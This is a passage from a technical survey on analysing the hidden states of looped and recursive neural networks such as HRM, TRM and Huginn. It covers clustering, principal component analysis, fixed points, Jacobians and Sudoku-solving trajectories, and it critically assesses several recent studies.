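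The researchers fed the network the alternating string 0101… and recorded the hidden state at the position where the answer appears. States four iterations apart were nearly the same, with an average cosine of about 0.95. K-means with four clusters gave an almost perfectly regular cycle after a brief delay at the start.

The hand-built parity network would also produce a cycle of four clusters. On the string 0101, the count of 1s is even after the first bit, odd after the second and third, and even after the fourth. Combined with the last symbol, this parity takes the network through clusters A, B, C and D in turn, and another 0 would return it to A. If the looped transformer takes in one bit per iteration, its four clusters could be the same combinations of parity and last symbol.

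However, a network that only counted iterations in fours would show the same cycle, because on an alternating string the iteration number determines both the parity and the last symbol. Kaissis and colleagues' next test helps to rule this out. They replaced the network's output layer with a rule that found the nearest of the four cluster centres and looked up its parity in a table learned from alternating strings. This rule was right on about 93% of the 40-bit test strings. A counter would always be at the same point in its cycle after 40 iterations, so it would give every string the same answer and be right only about half the time.

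The 93% applies only to the final hidden state, where any network that answers correctly must separate even from odd strings, however it computes the answer. The remaining 7% shows that the four centres do not fully describe the states that other strings produce. To test whether the network follows the parity machine step by step, an analyst could feed it random strings and check whether the cluster at each iteration matches the parity of the bits read so far.

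## Principal axes of the hidden states and what their size means

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states differ and measures how much of their variation lies along each. Unlike clustering, which groups states that lie close together, it also suits continuous structures such as the line of belief states. PCA alone can't establish that the direction with the most variation is the network's main computation, although analysts often assume it is.

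### From covariance to explained variance

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the hidden states and m their average. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − m)(xⱼ − m)ᵀ

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the separate dimensions, and the other entries measure how pairs of dimensions vary together. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the states along v is vᵀCv. The first principal axis is the direction that makes this number as large as possible. The second has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning:

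C vₖ = λₖ vₖ

The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along axis k. A state's position on the axis is its score, zₖ = vₖ · (x − m). The axis's share of the total variance, λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ, is its explained variance.

The eight states used earlier to compare agreement metrics show what this does and doesn't reveal. Let iteration move a state by 3 in either direction on one axis, and digit by 1 on another, with two cells at each point:

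| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Digit 7 | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The average is (0, 0), the variances are 9 for iteration and 1 for digit, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Iteration therefore accounts for 90% of the variance and digit for 10%.

Grouping the states by iteration leaves each one at a distance of 1 from its cluster's centre, for a total squared distance of 8, while grouping by digit gives a total of 8 × 9 = 72. K-means with two clusters will therefore group the states by iteration. But if the output head reads only the second coordinate and outputs 7 when it is positive, it gets every digit right, and setting the first coordinate to 0 would not change its outputs.

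Centring by iteration, as described earlier, leaves only the digit coordinate, so digit becomes the leading axis and holds all the variance.

Principal axes also have to be at right angles to each other, while the directions the network uses need not be. If digit moved the states by ±1 along (0.6, 0.8) instead, the second principal axis would lie about 40° away from that direction. Scores on this axis would still separate the digits, but pushing a state along it would not have the same effect as changing the state's digit.

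### What pooling does to the axes

When an analyst pools states over several iterations, the covariance matrix has two parts:

C = average covariance within an iteration + covariance of the iteration means

In the example, the first part contributes the digit variance of 1 and the second part contributes the iteration variance of 9. An analysis of one iteration has only the first part. Pooling over positions adds the differences between the average states of different cells, which may reveal row and column structure. Pooling over inputs adds the differences between puzzles. The leading axis of the same network could therefore be iteration in one study, grid position in another and difficulty in a third, so an explained variance means little unless the study reports which states it pooled.

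A single trajectory can produce a strong iteration axis even when its steps have no common direction. If a state takes five random steps of similar size in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the first principal axis of the six states, including the starting one, holds about 64% of their variance on average, and the scores on it have a correlation of about 0.99 with the iteration number. This happens because states further apart in time have had more steps in which to drift apart. A strong iteration axis is more informative when many inputs share it, since independent random walks would go in different directions.

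### Attributing an axis to a variable

PCA doesn't show what its directions represent, so early researchers interpreted them by inspection. In 1991, Elman extended his word-prediction experiments to sentences with relative clauses, ran PCA on the network's 70 hidden units and plotted how the scores changed from word to word. Sentences with singular and plural subjects separated along the second axis. To show how the network handled clauses inside clauses, he plotted the first axis against the eleventh. A grammatically important distinction can evidently lie on an axis well below the first few in variance. However, an analyst who can choose among 70 axes will probably find one that seems to match a given distinction, so it is safer to measure how closely every axis is related to every variable.

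The usual way to measure how an axis relates to iteration number is to correlate the states' scores on that axis with the iteration number. This detects only steady movement along the axis. If a state's scores at three consecutive iterations are 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is 0, even though the iteration completely determines the score.

For a class label such as digit, the usual measure is eta-squared, the share of the variance along an axis that lies between classes:

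η² = Σ_c n_c (z̄_c − z̄)² / Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²

Here n_c is the number of states in class c, z̄_c is their average score and z̄ is the average over all states. If two 4s score 0 and 1, and two 7s score 3 and 4, the class averages are 0.5 and 3.5 and the overall average is 2. The numerator is 2 × 1.5² + 2 × 1.5² = 9 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so η² is 0.9. Treating iteration as a class label also solves the problem with the scores 0, 1 and 0, because η² is then 1.

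The same formula works for whole states if we replace squared differences between scores with squared distances between vectors. It then gives the share of total variance that a factor accounts for, which equals the average of η² over all axes, weighted by the variance each axis explains. For iteration in the eight-state example, this share is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The shares of different factors can be added without counting any variance twice only if the factors are independent. If most late states are also solved, some of the same variance will count towards both "late" and "solved".

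A factor can also disappear from this sum even though it is perfectly readable at each iteration. Suppose the 7s sit at +1 on the digit axis at iteration 1 and at −1 at iteration 2, while the 4s do the reverse. Each digit then has the same average state over both iterations, so digit's share is 0, even though digit explains all of the variance at either iteration alone. Statisticians call this an interaction, and computing η² separately at each iteration will reveal it.

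### Iteration and class in a looped transformer

Balef and Eggensperger (2026), in *LoopICL*, scored axes this way in a looped transformer for tables, which repeats a single block of layers to predict the class of test rows from labelled rows. They pooled the states of the test rows over all iterations, kept the first ten axes, and scored each for iteration number, class, prediction uncertainty and row identity. Iteration was strongly concentrated in the first axis, and class in the next ones. In a comparison network with separate weights for each block, all four variables were more spread out across the axes.

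The scores can show where each variable is concentrated but not how strong it is, because Balef and Eggensperger divided each variable's ten scores by their sum. An axis with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets half the total if the other nine have 0.1, and so does an axis with 0.09 if the other nine have 0.01. They also used plain correlations for iteration and uncertainty but η², the share of variance explained, for class and row. These are on different scales, since a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only a quarter of the variance.

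Their comparison of step sizes bears more directly on what a large axis means. After each pass, the network moves only part of the way from its old state x to the block's output x̃:

x ← x + α(x̃ − x)

The researchers trained versions with α set to 1, 1/√L and 1/L, where L is the number of iterations, and plotted the first two axes for five two-class tasks. With 1/√L and 1/L, the first axis followed iteration and the second separated the classes. With 1/L, the states were almost evenly spaced along the first axis. With α = 1, the first axis accounted for 27.3% of the variance and separated the classes instead.

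All three versions learned the same task, and the one with α = 1 performed best within the range of iterations used in training. Changing α, which controls how far the state moves per pass, was enough to change which variable corresponded to the first principal axis. The versions might still differ in how they compute the answer, but these plots don't justify concluding that two of them mainly count iterations while the third mainly classifies.

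### How many dimensions TRM uses

PCA can also show how many axes are needed to rebuild the states. Çakar, Raghu and Zheng (*LASER*, 2026) used it this way on a TRM that finds shortest paths in 11 × 11 mazes. They wanted to save memory, because training has to store the network's activations from all 24 recursive steps. They report that these activations occupy a low-dimensional and effectively linear subspace.

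The main evidence comes from inside the MLP, the part of the block that processes each position separately. Each activation vector there has 3,072 numbers, and reconstructing it from the 128 leading axes gave a cosine similarity above 0.975 throughout training. The square of this cosine is the share of squared length that the axes keep, so 128 axes kept at least 95%. This share is nearly the same as explained variance because the activations average close to zero. Autoencoders, which can fit curved surfaces, did not reconstruct the activations meaningfully better.

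Comparing 128 with 3,072 probably overstates the result. In an MLP of the type this TRM uses, the block multiplies the 512-number state by a matrix to get two sets of 1,536 numbers. If those are the 3,072 activations, as the widths suggest, they span at most 512 dimensions. This step would then be concentrated in about a quarter of the available dimensions, which is still a real finding.

The compression method adds axes when the cosine falls below 0.95, and for the 512-wide activations it ended with 500 to 510 axes. Çakar and colleagues conclude that the core hidden state uses its full capacity. The hidden state does seem much harder to compress than the MLP, but these counts can't show that it is full. A cosine of 0.95 requires keeping about 90% of the squared length, and the best 463 of 512 axes always hold that much, whatever the data. The method therefore kept more axes than an exact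 PCA would need. For analysing trajectories, this means that "TRM is low-dimensional" describes a step within each iteration, not the state passed from one iteration to the next.

### From the largest axis to the main computation

When one principal axis holds most of the variance and tracks a certain variable, researchers usually conclude that the network mainly computes that variable. This assumes that a signal's share of the variance reflects its importance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that many common analyses rely on this assumption.

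In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) test this where both variables matter equally. They trained a feedforward network on strings of 32 bits to produce two outputs. The easy output copies one bit, and the hard output indicates whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new strings for both. They then analysed the last layer before the outputs, where the network has already computed both answers and only has to read them off.

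In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal axes showed two clean clusters separated by the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only two axes, the network still got every answer about the easy feature right, but its answers about the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Moving the states along either feature's direction flipped the answers for that feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed the smaller shift. The network therefore used both directions, despite a tenfold difference in variance.

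Each of the network's two outputs depends on one direction of the last layer, so only two directions can affect the answers. Much of the variance lies in other directions and has no effect on the outputs.

Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because they are learned first. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. A hard feature can also be computed in more ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four input bits, the gap closed. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

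Analysts can't use these biases to derive a correction that applies elsewhere. One family of image networks favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings gave the hard feature slightly more variance. Changing the method of analysis doesn't reliably help either. Lampinen and colleagues found similar distortions with cosine distances, and t-SNE plots also stopped showing the hard feature once the network had learned enough easy ones.

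None of these networks was recursive, and recursion weakens the argument in one respect. In a feedforward network, the last hidden layer affects only the outputs. For a linear output with weights w, axis k contributes a variance of (w · vₖ)²λₖ to the answer, so an axis orthogonal to w contributes nothing, however large λₖ is. In a recursive network, the state is also the block's input at the next iteration. A large iteration axis could therefore give the block information about which stage it has reached, even if the output head never uses that axis.

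Such an axis can also have an effect through normalisation, because many networks divide a state by its length. This division reduces the digit coordinate of the state (3, 1) from 1 to 0.32. If the iteration coordinate were 30 instead of 3, the digit coordinate would shrink to 0.03. The size of an axis therefore matters in a recursive network, but it doesn't establish what the axis is for.

### A few large dimensions, and states further along

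Sometimes the largest principal axis is little more than a single hidden-state dimension with an unusually large scale. If 511 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 30, that one dimension accounts for 900 of the total variance of 1,411, or 64%. PCA would return it as the first axis whether or not it carried useful information. Analysts can check for this by comparing the variances of the individual dimensions before running PCA.

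Çakar and colleagues checked their TRM for such dimensions and found none. The standard deviations of individual dimensions ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 in the MLP activations and from 0.9 to 1.4 in the attention activations. The researchers expect more extreme values in models trained on natural language, so the problem may be more serious in looped language models than in maze solvers.

The direction with the most variance may also have little influence on later states. Suppose a state has an iteration coordinate a and a digit coordinate b, with variances of 9 and 1 as before, and the next value of a is 0.1a + 5b. The current a contributes 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the variance of this new value, and b contributes 25 × 1 = 25. The iteration coordinate therefore has 90% of the variance at one iteration but accounts for less than 1% of its own variance at the next.

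Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with twelve layers. They treated the layers as successive steps and predicted a later state from a few directions of an earlier one, using either principal axes or directions from a fitted linear model of how the state changes between layers. On a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction with that many directions and 1 is the prediction from randomly chosen directions, principal axes beat the fitted directions by 0.48 when predicting one layer ahead, but by only 0.12 when predicting nine layers ahead.

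Dhor and Chen stress that the lead shrinks to near parity and does not reverse. The result therefore removes a reason to prefer principal axes for predicting distant states, but does not show that the alternative is better. The network they tested also has separate weights for each layer. A recursive network applies the same update at each step, so the directions that persist might be easier to find, or might coincide with the principal axes. Repeating the test on HRM or a looped language model would settle whether either is true.

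### What dominant axes are still good for

For any given number of axes, PCA finds the linear subspace that reconstructs the hidden states with the least squared error. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to measure importance, and that the directions in which the states move most are the right place to start when studying how they move. The even spacing in Balef and Eggensperger's plots is a property of that network's dynamics, whether or not the output depends on it.

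Large axes often matter to the output as well. The easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network dominated the variance and was also half of the task. When Dhor and Chen removed eight principal directions at one layer of GPT-2, the model's preference for the correct name in a simple sentence-completion task fell by 60%. Removing eight directions from their linear model reduced it by 25%, and removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%. A large axis is therefore a sensible candidate for further tests, but a small one may be too.

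Compression also works, but its success is limited evidence about the network's computation. With the 128-axis setting, Çakar and colleagues cut activation memory from 2.85 to 1.14 gigabytes, and the network solved 69.7% of mazes on average, against 62.3% without compression. Solve rates varied so much across the five training runs, with standard deviations of about 37 percentage points, that even a large loss could have gone unnoticed. The method also compresses only the copies of activations saved for calculating weight updates. The network still uses its full activations to produce an answer, so the result doesn't show that it could solve mazes without the discarded directions.

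Like scaling every dimension, giving every axis the same variance before clustering makes axes that hold only noise count as much as the rest. In the eight-state example, k-means would then favour neither iteration nor digit. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias. They see the same difficulty in experiments that alter hidden states, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to alter. Such an experiment can confirm that a large axis matters but miss a small one that matters just as much.

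## How hidden states change from one iteration to the next

Principal component analysis ignores the order of the states. When they spread out along an iteration axis, it can't show whether the network is still computing, has settled or is cycling through the same states. Researchers check this by measuring the steps between successive states and looking for where trajectories end.

### Steps, turns and endpoints

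In puzzle solvers and looped language models, the input x stays the same while the network applies one rule again and again: hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x). Let Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ be the step at iteration t. Two numbers describe it:

relative update: δₜ = |Δₜ| / |hₜ₋₁|

cosine of the turn: cos θₜ = (Δₜ · Δₜ₋₁) / (|Δₜ| |Δₜ₋₁|)

A relative update of 0.02 means the state moved by 2% of its own length. A cosine of 1 means it kept moving in the same direction, 0 means it turned at a right angle, and −1 means it reversed direction.

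A fixed point is a state h* that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*. A cycle is a set of states that the network visits in turn forever. Either one is an attractor if nearby trajectories move towards it, and its basin of attraction contains all the starting states that end up there. A rule for a single number shows all of this except a cycle:

h → 1.5h − 0.5h³

The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the values are 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and then almost exactly 1. Starting from −0.1, they approach −1 in the same way. So 1 and −1 are attractors, while 0 repels nearby states and forms the border between the two basins. Starting from 0.001, the value stays below 0.13 for 12 iterations and then reaches 0.99 within seven more. The state therefore seems to pause near 0 for a long time and then leap suddenly, even though 0 repels it.

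Small steps do not prove that a fixed point is near. A state that moves by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on in the same direction can travel any distance, even though its steps keep shrinking. The relative update also falls if the state vector grows longer. A safer test is to run the network for many more iterations and measure the distance from each earlier state to the last one.

### Finding fixed points and approximating the dynamics around them

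Running the network until its state stops changing finds only attractors, and only those whose basins contain the starting states. To find repelling fixed points as well, an analyst can search for states that minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The search starts from many points along real trajectories and adjusts h by gradient descent on q, leaving the weights unchanged. At a fixed point, q is exactly 0. If q gets stuck at a small positive value, the search has found a region where the hidden state changes slowly, but not a fixed point.

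Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network:

F(h* + ε, x) ≈ h* + Jε

Here ε is a small displacement and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each number of the state affects each number of the next state. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak among earlier studies of recurrent networks that used fixed points and Jacobians.

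Each iteration multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ by λ. The displacement shrinks if λ is between −1 and 1, and a negative λ also flips it to the other side. A pair of complex eigenvalues with size r and angle ω turns the displacement by ω at each iteration and scales it by r, which gives a spiral. In the one-number example, λ is 1.5 at the point 0, where displacements grow, and 0 at the points 1 and −1, where they shrink.

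The largest eigenvalue determines how long the state takes to settle. A displacement shrinks a thousandfold in 10 iterations if this eigenvalue is 0.5, but takes 135 if it is 0.95. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found such slow components near the solved states of HRM and of FPRM, a network that stops when its state stops changing. HRM's slow component was a spiral, and FPRM's flipped from side to side. To test the slow component's effect, they took a state close to the fixed point, halved or removed its displacement along that component, and let the unmodified network continue. The other directions responded as the Jacobian predicted. In FPRM, removing the slow component made the state settle sooner without changing the answer.

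This is strong evidence because the intervention changed only one component. However, Park and Rusch selected fixed points where the slow oscillation dominated, so the result doesn't show how common such fixed points are. They also found that suppressing FPRM's flips before the answer had stabilised made the network less accurate, so movement that only delays settling at the end may be useful earlier.

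### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues noticed that the states of some tokens in Huginn never settle. Some move in orbits, while others, which they called sliders, keep drifting in one direction. Park and Rusch say these patterns occur particularly on tokens that require extended computation.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted them on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They ran Huginn for 128 iterations and compared each token's state with its final state by cosine similarity. If the similarity was at least 0.95 in 90% of the iterations, the token counted as having reached a fixed point. Among the rest, a similarity that oscillated indicated an orbit, and one that climbed steadily indicated a slider. The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the question, made a difference:

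| System prompt | Orbits, share of tokens | Sliders, share of tokens | All tokens without a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a persona | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.83% |

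Geiping and colleagues plotted orbits using the persona prompt, the condition in which orbits are most common. Even with this prompt, orbits affect only about one token in 770. Padding had a smaller effect than the persona text, so prompt length does not fully explain the difference.

The counts depend on a generous definition of a fixed point. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of about 18°, so a state could keep circling within that angle of its final position and still count as having reached a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages vary with them, although orbits and sliders stayed rare under every setting they tried. They also counted by prompt rather than by type of token, so their figures don't show whether difficult tokens are more likely to orbit.

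### A separate fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues also examined how the hidden state changes between layers within each iteration. Suppose a block has two layers, where the first adds 4 and the second divides by 3. The block has a fixed point at 2, because (2 + 4)/3 = 2. But the state between the layers is 6, so the hidden state still alternates between 6 and 2 after the network has settled.

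The same reasoning works for any number of layers. If the whole block B leaves X unchanged, and Y is the state after its first layer, then running the remaining layers and the first one again returns Y. The state after each layer therefore has its own fixed point. An analyst who saved the state after each layer would find one cluster per layer, even once the states had stopped changing between iterations.

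The researchers ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state at iteration 128. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that others had converted into a looped model settled quickly. Their attention patterns, which determine how much each layer draws on each earlier token, also settled. In the converted Llama and Parcae, each pass through the loop also resembled a complete run through a comparable ordinary model. The spread of attention across their layers correlated with that of the ordinary models at 0.89 and 0.81, respectively. Huginn's correlation was −0.24, so a model can settle without this resemblance.

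Ouro's hidden states kept drifting without approaching a fixed point, although the steps between iterations became small. Ouro was trained with four iterations and this comparison ran it for far more, so the result is better evidence of how the model behaves in extended runs than of how it normally operates.

One likely reason is that Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again at each iteration. In untrained 12-layer networks, Blayney and colleagues found that adding the input at every iteration made most designs settle, though not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation. Without the repeated input, none settled. In one design, the states grew so long that each new step barely changed their direction, so the cosine between them approached 1 and the design appeared to settle.

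The researchers then varied stability directly by training small versions of Parcae in which each iteration multiplies the old state by a fixed number ρ before adding new contributions. Training used up to 16 iterations. With ρ = 0.25, the network predicted text equally well when run for longer, up to 128 iterations. With ρ = 1, its states kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond the training range. Since little else differed between the networks, this is good evidence that stability helps a looped model use more iterations than it trained on.

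### When tokens settle, and what training has to do with it

A model's tokens can settle to fixed points at different iterations. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count a token as settled from the first iteration after which its relative update stays below 2%. In Huginn, tokens later in the sequence sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14. A plot that averages all tokens at iteration 10 therefore mixes settled states with ones that are still changing.

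Huang and colleagues also describe a practical test of whether hidden states have settled. When a transformer processes a token, it reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each iteration. If the states have settled, using the last iteration's set for every iteration should work almost as well. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results in which this substitution barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse. The test adds to the distance measurements by showing whether the remaining differences between iterations affect the output.

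Looping a block does not by itself produce fixed points, and training strongly affects the result. Huang and colleagues trained models for five iterations and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by more than 25% when training sent the error signal back through all five iterations, but by at most 2% when it sent the signal back through only the last two. HRM's training also cuts the error signal between outer steps, which may partly explain why its solved states tend to settle.

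### Small loops and larger jumps

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model, similar to GPT-2, with three loops in a row. Layer 4 repeats by itself, then layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, and then layer 7 repeats by itself. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over the first 5 to 10 iterations. The jumps between loops were much larger than the average step inside one. They conclude that loops make fine adjustments, while the move from one loop to the next makes coarser changes.

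Comparing the jump into a loop with the average step inside it needs some caution, because the average depends on how many iterations the loop runs. If the steps measure 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their average is about 0.2 over 10 iterations and 0.1 over 20, so doubling the iterations roughly doubles the ratio of jump to average step without changing the jump. Each loop also has its own weights, and the model mixes random noise into the state as it enters a loop. Both could account for part of a large jump there.

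The cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 over training, which corresponds to turns of 49° to 60°. Pappone and colleagues also describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal, but these turns are well short of a right angle. A regular spiral with such turns would complete a circle in six or seven iterations. However, the figures are averages over tokens, so they could also come from a mix of tokens whose states move straight on and tokens whose states turn sharply.

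The researchers used this geometry to decide when to stop the loop, which ends once the difference between successive steps, |Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁|, falls below a threshold twice in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and left prediction quality nearly unchanged, whereas a rule that used only the size of the step lost quality at loose thresholds. This advantage may come from requiring two small values in a row rather than from the spiral. When two successive steps have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the difference between them is exactly as long as each step, so both measures would fall below the same threshold together.

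### Decoding the states into words

If a looped model reasons step by step in its hidden states, it might be possible to read the intermediate results. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Huginn with small arithmetic problems, using 16 iterations and telling the model to give only the answer. They decoded the states with the logit lens, which applies only the final conversion from vectors to token scores, and the coda lens, which first passes the state through the two layers that normally follow the loop.

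The two methods often decoded the same state differently. After the fourth and last layer of the loop, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". Some of this difference is expected, because each layer has its own fixed point and the layers after the loop receive only the fourth layer's output during training. Reading a word out of a state therefore depends on choosing a suitable decoder for that layer.

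Lu and colleagues next chose 67 problems that the model solved correctly and whose intermediate and final results were all single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked through the problem in order, 6 should rise up the list of likely tokens before 7 does. Instead, both rose quickly over the first few iterations, and the average curves showed no separate stages. In most examples, though, the two tokens swapped order at around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer.

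This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning, because the model could hold the intermediate result in a form that doesn't resemble the token "6", or compute both results within one pass through the four layers. On the harder problems in GSM8K, the extra iterations evidently did not replace written reasoning either. Without written reasoning, Huginn's score rose from 3.1% at four iterations to 4.9% at 32 and then levelled off, while written reasoning raised it to at least 24.9%. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Easy, however, Blayney and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy at recovering the correct answer from Huginn's states rose substantially over roughly the first 10 iterations. The early iterations therefore improve the states in some way, even if the improvement doesn't appear as a series of words.

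### HRM on easy and hard Sudokus

Fixed points have a special role in HRM because its training method assumes them. Differentiating h* = F(h*, x) with respect to the weights w gives

dh*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w

If J is close to zero, the first factor is close to 1, and training needs only the effect of the weights on the last update. In one dimension, this approximation is reasonable if J is 0.2, which makes the factor 1.25, but poor if J is 0.9, which makes it 10. More basically, the argument holds only if the network stops changing its state once it has found the answer.

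In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu tested whether HRM keeps a correct answer once it has found one. It did on the hard Sudokus in the test set. But on nearly complete grids, with only one row or even one cell missing, its states stayed stable only about 75% of the time. HRM often found the solution in the first few outer steps and then replaced it with a wrong one. In some cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single blank cell, partly because nothing forces it to keep the given digits in its output.

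The two results are compatible because the input is part of the update rule. A state that is a fixed point for a hard puzzle may not be one for an easy puzzle, even if both have the same solution. HRM was trained only on hard puzzles, so it had not been trained to remain stable on easy ones. When Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

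Averages give a misleading picture of how HRM solves the hard puzzles. The average error over all test puzzles falls smoothly from one outer step to the next, but the error on a single puzzle usually drops a little, stays level for many steps and then suddenly falls to zero. If ten puzzles each went from unsolved to solved in one step, at ten different times, their average error would also fall smoothly.

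Ren and Liu plotted individual trajectories on their first two principal axes and sorted them by eye into four types, without counting how often each occurs:

| Type | What the state does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the solution in the first few outer steps | correct |
| Non-trivial success | lingers in one place, then leaps to the solution | correct |
| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates | wrong |
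| Non-trivial failure | settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid | wrong |

For one non-trivial success, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points on the plane of the two axes. When it started near the correct endpoint, HRM reached the solution in one or two outer steps. When it started near the place where the state had lingered, it stayed there for a long and variable time, sometimes for the whole run. A clear border separated the two regions, so Ren and Liu call the endpoint and the lingering place rival attractors.

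"Attractor" is too strong a term for a place that the state eventually leaves. HRM's updates contain no randomness, so a state inside an attractor's basin can never leave it. The point where the state lingers could instead be a slow region, or a fixed point that attracts in most directions and repels in at least one, like a mountain pass. The plot is not enough to rule this out because it shows only two of the many directions in which the state can move.

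The wrong endpoints are plausible grids when judged by their number of conflicts. Ren and Liu counted a conflict for each repeated digit in a row, column or box, so a row with two 5s adds one. In the example they plotted, the number of conflicts rose slightly between the wrong endpoint and the right one before falling to zero. A network that reduced conflicts at every step would therefore get stuck at the wrong endpoint. Ren and Liu consider it premature to conclude that HRM works this way, and a plot of a single plane from one puzzle could not establish it.

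### Whether HRM is guessing

Ren and Liu interpret the plateaus and leaps as guessing. They think HRM settles into the first fixed point it reaches, correct or not, instead of improving its answer step by step. If so, more attempts should help, so they created extra ones by swapping digits in the puzzle, for example exchanging every 1 and 7, and by running ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. The final answer was the most common one among the runs that HRM's halting head had stopped.

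| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| HRM alone | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Swapped digits | 73.2% |
| Swapped digits and ten saved versions | 85.4% |
| Both, with simplified puzzles in training | 96.9% |

The rise to 96.9% shows that many failures depend on details unrelated to the puzzle's difficulty, since swapping digits leaves its logic unchanged. But extra attempts would also help a solver that reasoned carefully and sometimes made mistakes. The attempts also don't behave like independent guesses. If each had an independent 55% chance of success, nine attempts would include a correct answer for 99.9% of puzzles, yet swapping digits reached only 73.2%. Either the attempts tend to fail on the same puzzles, or the vote often picks a wrong answer.

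Filling the blanks of a hard Sudoku at random would almost never produce the solution, so each of HRM's "guesses" must involve a good deal of computation. The word "guess" better describes how HRM ends up in one basin instead of another. It also fits Sudoku better than mazes. On 30 × 30 mazes, HRM nearly always succeeded in the first few outer steps or not at all, and most failures came from leaving the solution after finding it. Extra attempts still raised maze accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%.

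### Running TRM for 512 steps

A trajectory that looks stuck after 16 outer steps may only be slow. Krishna and colleagues therefore ran two trained TRMs, one with attention and one with an MLP in its place, for 512 outer steps on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus. Between steps 16 and 512, the share of puzzles solved at least once rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the attention version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the MLP version. In both, more than two-thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations. A second attention network gained less, rising from 52.1% to 72.6%.

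For the first attention network, 592 puzzles were early (solved by step 16), 283 were late (solved afterwards) and 125 were persistent (still unsolved at step 512). The persistent puzzles were not harder by the usual rating, which counts how often a conventional solver has to backtrack. Their median rating was 20, compared with 27 for the early puzzles.

At step 16, the median relative update of z was 0.025 for early puzzles and 0.763 for late ones. Persistent puzzles moved about as much as late ones, so a large update indicates that a trajectory has not finished, but not whether it will succeed. Late trajectories did not slow down as they approached the solution. Their median relative update of y was 0.238 at the step just before the first correct answer and 0.878 at the solving step, after which movement dropped sharply. In 99.3% of late puzzles, the change in y at the solving step was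 the largest up to that point.

The waiting times look somewhat like those that repeated attempts would produce. A quarter of the late puzzles were solved by step 33, half by step 62 and three-quarters by step 130. Counting from step 16, these waits are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 6.7. A constant chance of success at every step would give 1 : 2.4 : 4.8, and if that chance varied between puzzles, the later waits would be relatively longer, as they are here. This agrees with Ren and Liu's description of sudden success after many attempts, although a slow deterministic search could produce similar times.

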